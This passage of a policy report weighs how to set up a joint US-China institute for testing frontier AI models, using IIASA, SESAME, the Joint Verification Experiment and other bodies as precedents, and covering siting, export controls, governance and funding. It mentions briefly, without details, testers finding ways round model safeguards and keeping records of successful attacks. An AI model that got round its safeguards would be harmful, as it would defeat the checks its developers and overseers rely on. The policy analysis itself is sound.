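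The scientific results are respectable. Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025), in *SESAME*, count 1,038 research proposals from 45 countries over eight years and 133 publications by March 2025. All three have worked for SESAME or CERN, but they say SESAME's other aim, peace, "remains elusive". Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024) includes a similar verdict, that SESAME's contribution to peace is "just a drop in the ocean". A researcher who had shared the guest house there with an Iranian found such meetings pleasant but not unique to SESAME. Visitors staying on site mix with each other, but less with the staff, most of whom take the four o'clock bus home to Amman.

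Membership has not benefited everyone equally either. Abbany (2019) found in *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East* that Palestinian scientists had yet to benefit from the laboratory in 2019, often because their universities lacked the resources to prepare proposals it would accept. Palestinian users have since taken part in at least one study there, on ancient glass.

SESAME's endurance is more impressive. In January 2010 a bomb in Tehran killed an Iranian physicist who had attended a SESAME council meeting days earlier. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, yet the council met again six months later. In the spring of 2026 the United States and Israel fought a war against Iran with the stated aim of stopping it from building an atomic bomb, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The SESAME council met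 in Grenoble, France, on 19 and 20 May. ESRF (2026), the synchrotron that hosted the meeting, still listed both Iran and Israel as members, but its announcement does not say whether delegates from both countries came.

Part of the explanation may be that SESAME requires little cooperation between its members' scientists. A team brings a sample, measures it and takes the data home, so an Israeli and an Iranian can use the same machine without ever looking at each other's work. At an AI institute, however, the scientists' job would be to examine the other side's work.

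### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment was a pair of nuclear tests rather than a lasting body, but its difficulties were much closer to those of AI evaluation, because the two sides were measuring each other's weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to check the limit.

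American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. Explosions of the same size produce different readings in different kinds of rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts who did not allow for this had overestimated Soviet tests and wrongly accused Moscow of cheating. Others thought distant seismic readings were too imprecise for the purpose, and *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the dispute. The US government preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing shows how powerful the explosion was. CORRTEX can be more accurate than distant seismic readings, but the foreign team has to work at the test site.

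At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out their measuring methods together. Each would explode one device at its own site, and both teams would measure both explosions on site with their own equipment. The Americans flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX gear to the Soviet Union, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviets let them bring their own rig and drill a hole to American specifications at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, a US official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*.

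The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, well under the limit. The two governments later agreed on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

The United States went into the experiment favoring its own method, CORRTEX. On the day of the first test, the White House said it hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept that method (Reagan Library, 1988). But the Soviets did not have to take CORRTEX on trust, because they could compare its results with their own measurements of the same explosion.

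Several participants thought the human contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). The two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for years afterwards, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War would also have made that easier, so it is hard to know how much the experiment contributed.

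### How far the comparison holds

All three projects began during a thaw in relations: IIASA around the time of the Glassboro summit, SESAME after the Oslo Accords, and the experiment under Gorbachev. IIASA and SESAME then survived much worse relations, which suggests that a joint body is easier to keep than to create. Today's opening is narrower, because although Trump and Xi have backed talks on AI, their dispute over chips continues. These three cases probably also make cooperation look easier than it is, because projects that fail early are seldom written about.

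IIASA's bargain depended on the two sides wanting different things. The Americans believed they had management methods to teach, and the Soviets wanted to learn them. AI has a similar imbalance. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that research on frontier AI safety is longer established in the United States than in China, and argues that both have experience worth sharing. But American officials would be much warier of teaching tests for dangerous abilities than of teaching hospital management, because those tests can also serve as instructions.

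The non-governmental form would help less than it did in 1972, because the United States and China recognise each other. Taiwan's status could still become a problem, as East Germany's was, if other members joined. The Carnegie Endowment recommends unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects. Academies could run an institute that studied testing methods, but they could not give a foreign team access to a secret model.

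IIASA is weakest as a precedent here, because it lasted partly by avoiding anything strategic and doing no confidential research. An AI institute could be as cautious and study only methods and public models, but it would then do little that the allied network does not already do. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a warning against such caution. It left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification, as noted in a War on the Rocks article about limits on AI, and the superpowers kept testing underground.

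The Joint Verification Experiment did deal with a strategic technology, and its basic design would transfer well. American and Chinese teams could try both sides' tests on a model with published weights before either side had to reveal anything valuable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also draws on past cooperation and discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The experiment was also quick because its task was narrow. It took nine months from the summit to the second explosion, while IIASA took six years to found and SESAME 24 years from the first conversation to the opening.

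However, the nuclear teams had a great advantage over AI testers, because they were measuring a single physical quantity and their governments had already agreed on the limit. AI testers have no single unit like the kiloton, since a model may be good at finding software flaws and poor at biology. The United States and China also have not agreed on any limit.

The two governments also do not own most of the models. In 1988 each government controlled its bombs and test sites, so the two leaders could order the experiment and expect it to happen. The US government relies on American companies' consent even for its own tests, so it could not promise China access to their models on its own. The companies would have to be part of the negotiations, which was not necessary in any of the three precedents. They may be open to some cooperation. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US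 & China to pace AI* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But letting a rival state's testers examine an unreleased model would be a much bigger step than supporting such tools.

### Other bodies with narrower tasks

Five other bodies offer evidence on particular questions of design, such as who should inspect whom and who should publish the result.

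| Body | Members | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA | Organisations from 12 Eastern and Western countries at its founding | Research on shared problems | Outlasted the Cold War; good research, little effect on policy |
| SESAME | Eight members, including Iran and Israel | Shared X-ray source for research | Productive and still open; little effect on peace |
| Joint Verification Experiment | United States and Soviet Union | Compare ways of measuring nuclear tests | Helped bring a treaty into force in 1990 |
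| International Science and Technology Center, Moscow | Russia, United States, European Union, Japan and others | Fund civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists | Russia left in 2015; the centre moved to Kazakhstan |
| Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency (ABACC) | Brazil and Argentina | Inspect both countries' nuclear material | In operation since the early 1990s |
| Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, UK | Huawei, with a British-led oversight board | Check Huawei equipment for security flaws | Found serious flaws; Britain later barred Huawei from its 5G networks |
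| Chemical weapons laboratories | National laboratories in many states, including the United States, Russia and China | Analyse samples for the chemical weapons watchdog | Confirmed the use of sarin in Syria in 2013 |
| Test-ban data centre, Vienna | States that have signed the 1996 nuclear test ban | Collect and analyse signals from monitoring stations | Detected all six declared North Korean tests, although the treaty was not in force |

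## Where should the institute be located?

IIASA is in neutral Austria, and SESAME is in Jordan. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow, in the country whose weapons scientists it paid. An AI institute could follow any of these examples, but export laws could block a model or a shipment of chips even where scientists from both sides can travel freely.

### What a site has to provide

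The host country must let nationals of both rivals enter and stay. The institute also needs legal protection, normally through a headquarters agreement, a treaty or contract in which the host state grants an international body legal status, privileges and immunities. Such agreements typically bar police from the premises without the director's permission, stop local courts from demanding the body's files, and protect staff from lawsuits over their official work. A testing institute would particularly need the protection for files, because without it a developer unhappy with a result could ask a local judge to order the release of the test logs.

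A headquarters agreement protects an institute only as far as the host is willing to honour it. The United States has one with the United Nations, yet in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him speak. Immunities in the host country also do not limit what the rival states can do to their own citizens. For example, an American engineer who broke US export law in Geneva could still be prosecuted at home.

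The institute would need fairly modest amounts of computing and power, because testing a model takes much less of both than training one. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory and draws about 14 kilowatts, so two servers can hold one copy. Running a hundred copies at once would take 1,600 chips and about 3 megawatts, plus cooling. Most developed countries could supply the electricity, but permission to import the chips is harder to get.

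The site should also be somewhere skilled people are willing to live, in a country that neither rival can easily pressure. IIASA's founders found that these two aims conflicted.

### How IIASA ended up near Vienna

The Americans did not want Vienna at first. In 1967 McGeorge Bundy's team heard in Western capitals that neutral cities lacked the range of experts the centre would need, and the White House had no objection to London or Paris. Two years later the team sent a questionnaire to academics it hoped to recruit. Those who commented on location ranked Vienna very low, but this is weak evidence because McDonald cites only four replies.

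The Americans seemed for a while to have won, because in July 1969 the negotiators reached an unwritten agreement in Moscow that included a site in Britain. But Philip Handler, who took over the American side of the talks under Nixon, never learned of the agreement, according to a member of his team. By May 1970 the Soviets were pressing for Vienna. They liked its neutrality, its low cost of living and its closeness to home, as well as the buildings and tax treatment that the Austrian government was offering. They also mentioned that Austrians rarely went on strike.

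France, Italy, West Germany and Britain made offers too, but by October 1971 only Austria and France remained, and West Germany had come to support Vienna. France proposed a site at Fontainebleau, near Paris, then withdrew it early in 1972 as the estimated renovation cost kept rising. By March, Handler and the chief Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, had nearly agreed on Vienna. They kept this private to preserve their bargaining power and to give France time to make a better offer.

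Laxenburg, a former Habsburg palace outside Vienna, won a divided vote on 6 September 1972. Austrian funding made it much cheaper than a French site. Austria also offered exemptions from taxes and customs duties. France could match these only through an intergovernmental agreement, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign.

Laxenburg also needed a great deal of work. The palace had stood empty for 18 years, and the Austrian government renovated it from 1973 to 1981, according to IIASA, which still occupies it. Austria was willing to pay for the work. It was courting international bodies generally, and in 1966 had offered to build a centre in Vienna for UN organisations, according to UN Vienna's *History of the Vienna International Centre*. IIASA benefited from having such neighbours, because the International Atomic Energy Agency lent it office space and staff while it was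 getting started.

The recruits' low opinion of Vienna mattered less than the Americans had feared. Howard Raiffa persuaded the mathematician George Dantzig and the economist Tjalling Koopmans to come, mainly by promising interesting research, and an American fund topped up some salaries. Good people will probably move to a second-choice city for work they cannot do elsewhere, such as examining a rival's frontier models.

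Although IIASA was on neutral ground, US export and re-export rules still applied to its equipment, and by the end of the 1980s the institute had introduced new procedures to satisfy the US government.

### A centre in one member's capital

The ISTC shows the risk of basing an institute in the territory of one of its main parties. On 11 August 2010 Russia's president decreed that the country would withdraw from the centre's founding agreement. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The ISTC's notice, *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, does not explain Russia's reasons.

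The centre needed the almost five years it had to move. It already had a branch in Kazakhstan, and in December 2011 the head of the Kazakh academy of sciences agreed to take the headquarters. A deal for offices at Nazarbayev University followed two years later, according to The Astana Times' *Nazarbayev University to Host International Science and Technology Centre*. The members initialled a new agreement in June 2015, according to ISTC's *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center*. They signed it only on 9 December, when Kazakhstan officially became the host state, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The Moscow office had by then been closed for nearly five months.

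Papers about the centre's work in Russia stayed behind and went to two Russian archives. In an AI institute, the equivalent papers would include test logs, unpublished test tasks and records of successful attacks. If the host withdrew, they would stay with the government that the other side least wanted to have them.

The ISTC could survive the move because it mostly funded other people's research. A laboratory full of licensed chips would be much harder to relocate. A neutral host might also ask an institute to leave, but it would have less reason to, since the institute would not be testing models made by the host's companies.

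### Why weights and chips are harder to place than people

If relations break down, scientists can go home, but a government that has let model weights leave the country can never be sure of getting every copy back. Both rivals therefore have reason to control where weights go, though their rules on this are unsettled.

If Washington had put a model under export control, giving its weights to a Chinese tester in Geneva would pose much the same legal problem as giving them to one in Beijing. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, and a similar handover abroad counts as a re-export. The United States has no export category for weights in force. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's planned category in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*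 explains. But handing over weights would probably still count as a release of technology, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company.

Access through an interface ought to be easier. Frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic normally stay on servers in the United States while people abroad send prompts and get answers, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes. The users never see the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

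But on 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, even those inside the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

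The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether the order was lawful, because answering a prompt reveals none of the underlying technology. The government's best reply is probably that the answers can be used for distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but it would be little help to testers who lost access halfway through an experiment.

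The apparent reason for the order was that the government, as Anthropic understood it, had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. This is even more awkward for a joint institute, because its testers would look for such weaknesses and it could lose access to a model by finding one.

China's draft rules distinguish more clearly between model weights and access to a model. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public, for example through an open-source release, would be exempt. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register some transfers while they wait for the final rules.

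According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the restrictions on core model technology would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. ERNIE 5.0, a Chinese model with secret weights, exceeds the parameter threshold, so its developer would presumably need a licence to install it at an institute abroad. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten, but the exemption would cover it because its weights are public. Beijing would ban outright the export of models trained on what it classes as core national data.

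The same rules could also cover test materials. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Depending on the final wording, Chinese staff might need permission to bring their own cyber tests to the institute.

China has not promised to keep access through interfaces unrestricted either. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

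Chips raise a separate problem. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to or for companies based in China, wherever the data centre is (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An institute half-run by Chinese academies is not obviously a Chinese company, but it might run a Chinese company's model on its machines for weeks. According to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, so the exemption the institute needs would probably require support from well above the bureau's officials.

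### Comparing the candidates

| Option | Entry for short visits | Political ties | US chip rules since November 2026 | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No visa for either side | Close US defence partner, but not a treaty ally | Licence needed, with an exception for US-based buyers | Has an immunities law; hosts APEC's secretariat |
| Switzerland | Chinese visitors need a visa | Neutral; outside the EU and NATO | No licence requirement for the country as a whole | Can grant immunities to many kinds of international body |
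| Austria | Chinese visitors need a visa | Neutral, but in the EU | No licence requirement for the country as a whole | Gave IIASA privileges despite its non-governmental status |
| United Arab Emirates | No advance visa for either side | Hosts US forces; trades heavily with China | Licence needed | Hosts the International Renewable Energy Agency |
| Twin sites | Visas generally needed in both directions | Each half is on one rival's soil | Chinese half needs a licence or Chinese chips | Needs an agreement with each rival |
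| No single site | Little travel | Depends on where the office is | Few or no chips to import | Covers a small office and its files |

A host country's entry rules for tourists and business visitors matter little, because a headquarters agreement can give long-term staff a right to live there. The more important differences between possible hosts are in their access to chips and their exposure to pressure.

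Singapore has the strongest technical case. Its own institute has led several of the allied network's joint tests, so it has staff who know how to run the same evaluation in several countries. But under the November rule, Singapore and four other countries now need licences for advanced chips, because Washington fears that chips sent there will end up in China. An American cloud company could probably avoid the licence requirement by owning the machines, but then a company from one of the rival states would be in charge of them.

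Beijing can also put pressure on organizations based in Singapore. Manus, a company that developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and banned the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off, according to 荣. Beijing's leverage came more from the company's Chinese origins than from any power over Singapore, but a joint institute would also have Chinese staff and technology.

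Switzerland looks somewhat better. Zurich has a leading technical university and a large Google research centre, and Geneva has decades of experience with international bodies. But Switzerland can still be pressured. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and that November it agreed to lower the rate to 15%. Austria is harder to single out in a trade dispute because the EU negotiates on its behalf, but it also has to apply EU sanctions, and the EU belongs to the allied testing network. Vienna has fewer AI specialists than Zurich. Austria could still be the cheaper choice if it were as generous as it was in 1972.

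The Emirates' main attraction is abundant power for data centres, but an institute using a few megawatts would not need it. American forces are stationed there, and Iran, recently at war with the United States, is just across the Gulf. London would be the easiest place to hire experienced testers, and the Americans thought it would be the easiest place to recruit for IIASA too. But Britain is a treaty ally of the United States and coordinates the allied network, so China would have little reason to accept London.

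### Two sites, or none

Twin sites would follow the pattern of the Joint Verification Experiment. Chinese testers would travel to the United States to examine American models, and Americans would go to China, so no weights would have to cross a border. Either government could shut its own site at any time, but it would expect to lose access to the other site in return. The visitors would work under the rival's surveillance, and some of the best-qualified people on both sides might refuse to go or fail to get a visa.

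An institute without a single site would have a small office somewhere neutral and testers who access the models through interfaces. It would be cheap, and it would fit China's draft rules and, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, American law. But remote testers cannot easily tell whether a company has connected them to the model it claims. A data centre checked by both sides might ease that problem.

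Switzerland or Austria could suit this arrangement well. The staff would live and work together there, while secret weights stayed in the countries where they were developed. Models with public weights could run at the neutral site, because China's draft exempts them and American export restrictions have so far not covered them, as Tech Policy Press points out. The institute would then need Washington's approval mainly for the chips.

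## Who should control it, who should pay, and what if one side leaves?

Even with a good host, an institute's members can block its decisions, stop paying or leave. The two blocs at IIASA prepared for the first risk by giving each other a veto, but they were less prepared for a member to stop paying or leave. When the US government withdrew its support in 1982, the institute survived largely because a group of well-connected Americans improvised.

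### Treaty, academies or contract

Governments could create a joint institute by treaty, leave it to their national academies of science (as they did with IIASA), or have an agency on each side sign a contract.

A treaty carries the most authority. It can oblige both governments to issue visas, license chips and pay their dues, and host states routinely give treaty bodies immunities. But the US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, which would be hard to get for an institute shared with China. Presidents often avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, which a later president can abandon more easily. Even a treaty does not stop a government from leaving. Russia left the science centre in Moscow by presidential decree, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving dozens of international bodies. One was a Helsinki centre on hybrid threats that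 the United States had helped to found in 2017, according to Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations*.

Academies can sign a charter without asking a legislature, although IIASA still took six years to set up. But they can't license chips or grant access to a company's model, which are the things an AI institute would need most. The institute's immunities also depend on what the host country is willing to grant, as IIASA's did in Austria.

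A contract between agencies is the quickest route. The United States and the Soviet Union arranged the Joint Verification Experiment directly and finished it in about nine months. But an agency can promise only what it controls, and CAISI cannot make an American company submit a model. Congress can also forbid this kind of work. Since 2011, it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China without special clearance. A contract can also expire. The science and technology agreement that the United States and China signed in 1979 expired in August 2024, and when they renewed it that December, they limited it to basic research.

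| Form | Speed | Authority over models and chips | Immunity | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Slow if legislatures must approve | Can bind both governments | Normal for such bodies | A government gives formal notice |
| Body of national academies | No legislature needed, but IIASA took six years | None | Depends on the host | A government can stop paying, but another academy can take over the seat |
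| Contract between agencies | Possibly months | Only what each agency already has | None without a separate deal with the host | Either agency can let it lapse |

It would probably work best to combine a short executive agreement with an institute that is a separate legal body. The agreement could cover model access, export licences and visas, which only governments can grant. The institute could be set up under the host's law, with academies or similar organisations as its members, so it would still exist if the agreement lapsed. It could do much less without the agreement, but it could still test models with public weights.

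### How IIASA shared power

In the negotiations over IIASA, the Soviet Union most wanted a strong governing Council and the United States most wanted a director with room to act. The negotiators therefore understood that the Council's chairman would be Soviet and the director American. Jermen Gvishiani became chairman and Howard Raiffa became director. McDonald draws the general lesson that people can often reach agreement because their interests differ.

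A chairman from one side can also make concessions that the other side could not have imposed. At the first Council meeting, Gvishiani announced that English would be the only official language. When a Soviet member began speaking in Russian, Gvishiani let him finish one sentence and then told him to try English.

An AI institute could not divide the posts so neatly, because its director would decide how the staff carry out each test, and neither government would want a rival's citizen in that job for long. Americans and Chinese could alternate as director every three years, the length of a director's term at IIASA, with a deputy from the other side. Or both governments could agree on a director from a third country.

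The first version of IIASA's voting rule required a four-fifths majority. With twelve founding members, that would have meant ten votes, and any three founders could have blocked a decision. By October 1971 the planners had moved to a simple majority of the Council, provided that it included three quarters of the founders. A decision then needed nine founders' votes, and any four could block it. Five founders came from the Eastern bloc and seven from the West, so either bloc could stop a proposal, even if the East lost one vote or the West lost three. Neither superpower could block a proposal without the votes of three other founders.

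The rule also protected the founders from newcomers. Five more countries had joined by 1977, making seventeen members. A simple majority of seventeen is nine, so any nine founders who agreed had a majority without a new member's vote.

This arithmetic worked because the Soviet Union could count on its allies. China has no comparable bloc, and on a board of twelve it could not be sure that three others would always vote with it. An AI institute would do better to name the two powers in the rule, so that a major decision needs both the American and Chinese votes and a majority of the other members.

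The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of a planned $3 million budget, and the other members would split the last third equally. With twelve members, that meant $1 million from each superpower and $100,000 from each of the other ten. The negotiators also considered basing dues on national income or science budgets, but even East Germany and Poland, which that should have helped, preferred the simpler formula.

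An AI institute would cost more. Running a hundred copies of a very large model would take 1,600 chips, which would fill 200 servers. At roughly half a million dollars per server, the hardware would cost about $100 million, before salaries. Either government could easily afford its share. The greater danger is that one of them would use its dues as leverage, as Russia did at the Arctic Council, an intergovernmental forum for the polar region. In 2024 Russia suspended its annual payments until "real work" resumed with every member taking part, according to Reuters' *Russia suspends annual payments to Arctic Council, RIA agency reports*.

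### The price of a veto

Mutual suspicion also slowed IIASA's daily work. Every cheque that Raiffa signed needed a second signature from a Soviet deputy director, Letov. Letov was often in Moscow and Raiffa in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the institute had no building, no staff and a great deal to buy. McGeorge Bundy, who still ran the Ford Foundation, helped to get round this by arranging for the foundation to give Raiffa a discretionary fund. From time to time Raiffa showed the Council what he had spent and asked it, if it approved, to refill the fund from IIASA's regular budget, which it always did.

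The Soviets lost very little by this. They could still examine the spending and refuse to refill the fund, though only after Raiffa had paid the bill. An AI institute could work the same way. The board would approve a programme of tests and a budget for the year, the director would order individual runs, and auditors from both sides would check the records afterwards. Requiring both sides to sign in advance makes sense only for steps that no audit can undo, such as copying a model's weights or handing over instructions for a successful attack.

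Vetoes do the most damage when an organisation cannot continue without a fresh decision. The World Trade Organization appoints the judges of its appeals body by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A joint institute could stall in the same way if the two governments failed to agree on a director or a budget. Its charter should therefore provide that, until they agree, the director stays in post, last year's budget carries on, and tests already in the programme go ahead.

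The founders could go further and make some decisions hard to block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another member, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. States may well hesitate to use a power that others could use against them, so a strong rule does not guarantee that anyone will be tested.

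The veto seems to have done IIASA little harm. Its Council has taken nearly all its decisions by consensus, and the veto mattered mainly because it reassured both blocs enough to join. But IIASA avoided strategic subjects, so its members seldom had much to lose from a decision. An AI institute's members would be most tempted to use a veto when a test was about to embarrass them. Neither power would join without a veto, so it makes sense to limit what it covers. Each should be able to block changes to the charter, budget increases, new members, the choice of director and new categories of test, but not a test in an approved category once it has begun.

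### How IIASA lost Washington and got it back

Ronald Reagan's administration preferred isolating the Soviet Union to building ties with it. In 1981 it proposed to halve the budget of the National Science Foundation division that paid American dues to IIASA, and the division chose to drop IIASA altogether. The division said that other programmes mattered more, the Soviets did not reciprocate, and the research was poor. Several hundred American scientists wrote to protest, several Western European governments asked the US government to reconsider, and Congress restored the money for 1982.

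The administration cut the funding again in its next budget and added national security to its three earlier reasons. A British magazine had accused a Soviet official at IIASA of spying. Congress again rejected the first three reasons. It deferred to the president on security, but said it was "not clear that all the evidence has been fully evaluated". The National Academy of Sciences, which held the American seat, reviewed classified documents and still thought it should stay in IIASA.

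On 20 March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that the government was withdrawing all its support. He complained again of Soviet abuse of the institute and a lack of reciprocity. He also wrote that it would be inappropriate to stay while the United States was showing its displeasure over martial law in Poland. IIASA could have tightened its security or improved its research, but it had no control over events in Poland.

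The government could stop paying for the American membership, but it did not hold the membership itself. A group of IIASA's American supporters, including its first two directors, had been organising since December 1981. They arranged for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Cambridge, to take over the membership. The two academies and IIASA passed matching resolutions, and the transfer took effect on 1 January 1983, a little over nine months after Keyworth's letter.

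For 1983 the new member raised $1.15 million, or 57% of its dues. Full dues were therefore about $2 million, and IIASA was short by almost $900,000. The Soviet Union paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before, and ignored a 6% increase meant to cover Austrian inflation.

The Soviet Union nearly left too. Aleksei Kosygin, who had backed the institute from the start, died in 1980, and Soviet officials asked why their country should pay when the US government did not. In 1982 senior officials decided to withdraw. Gvishiani then brought together Communist Party secretaries to lobby Guri Marchuk, the new head of the State Committee for Science and Technology. Marchuk hesitated, then agreed and persuaded Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and would lead the country by the end of the year.

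Other members were less patient. Britain's Royal Society withdrew, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan. It later retracted its criticism of the plan but never rejoined. A British engineering academy offered to take its place but could not find the money. French support declined unevenly until the Council ended France's membership in 1993.

American government money returned slowly. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to consider individual IIASA projects. The American Academy asked for $500,000 for six of them in October 1985, and the National Security Council turned down the request 17 months later. Later requests brought in $455,000 in the 1987 fiscal year and $845,000 in 1989, but each review took more than a year because it included a security check. By 1987 the American member was paying about half of what it owed, and most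 Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion. IIASA's Council rewrote the scale of dues to match what members were actually paying.

In 1989 the American Academy gave Washington until the end of the year to restore full support, or it would leave IIASA. On 28 December the White House science adviser, Allan Bromley, telephoned to say that President George H. W. Bush was determined to take part. The government still refused to pay ordinary dues, but it would fund a research programme on global environmental change and on the former planned economies. McDonald gives three causes for the change. Bush wanted new centres for climate research after other countries had criticised the American position at a conference that November, the Soviet threat was fading, and the academy had lobbied hard, which was the only one of the three causes that IIASA's supporters controlled.

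McDonald thinks the institute would have been much less likely to survive if the United States and the Soviet Union had been its only members. This is a good reason to bring other countries into an AI institute, even if the two powers dominate it. Private money was just as important. No other member in IIASA's history has raised enough to survive a complete loss of government funds. The American Academy could because the United States has large foundations interested in such work. A Chinese academy would have few comparable sources of funding, so private money would offer more protection if Washington withdrew its support than if Beijing did. Money alone would not be enough for an AI institute, which would also need export licences that foundations cannot issue.

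### Staying together after 2022

IIASA has since kept members whose countries are at war. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, including those of Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. The Russian Academy of Sciences, which IIASA describes as the successor to the Soviet founding member, still has a seat on the Council, and one of the Council's vice chairs is American.

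IIASA's funding is less secure. Members' contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and staff accepted temporary personal sacrifices to help balance the budget. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded $4,190,400 to cover American contributions for five years, according to HigherGov, a database of US government awards. That is about $838,000 a year, less than the American Academy raised privately in 1983, even without adjusting for inflation. China will double its contribution from 2026. IIASA's founders had prevented such a shift by fixing equal payments for the two largest members. An AI institute should do the same, so that neither side can gain influence by paying more.

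IIASA's managers rank disruption by outside financial and political decisions as the greatest risk the institute faces, although an October 2026 essay on its website, *From Cold War bridge to global mediator*, describes it as "ground that answers to no government".

The arrangement that saved the American seat in the 1980s may also be weaker now. The annual report lists the National Academy of Sciences as the US member, as does the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*. But the institute's web page on the United States lists the National Science Foundation, a government agency. If the foundation holds the seat, an administration could end the membership without persuading an academy.

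The academies rely heavily on federal money. Their research arm lost more than 50 government contracts in 2025 and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to the American Institute of Physics. FABBS's *Uncertain Future for U.S. Participation in International Scientific Disciplinary Unions* (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation was also reconsidering funding for the academy's boards for international scientific unions. An academy this dependent on federal money might hesitate to defy a White House that wanted it to leave a joint AI institute.

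In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council instead stopped new collaborations with Russia and suspended its observer status, according to *Russian scientists face isolation following invasion of Ukraine*. It also suspended the appointment of new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, as Control Design's *CERN Council furthers response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported. In December 2023 the council decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

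However, CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. Russia hosts that institute and provides most of its budget, but other countries belong to it too. Its physicists could therefore keep working with CERN after colleagues at Russian national laboratories had to stop.

Whether CERN, ALLEA and IIASA kept ties with Russia probably depended more on who had the votes than on their legal form. Academies run IIASA and also make up ALLEA, their European federation, but the two responded differently. ALLEA suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, as it announced. IIASA kept both the Russian and the Ukrainian academies, and its director signed a letter in *Nature* arguing against isolating Russian science, according to IIASA's *Pleas for peace*. Russia had no vote at CERN, which governments run, and Ukraine's supporters dominated ALLEA,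 whereas Russia is a founding member of IIASA and sits on its Council with China, India and Iran. In a joint institute with a mutual veto, neither power could expel the other, so a break would happen only if one of them chose to leave.

### Company money

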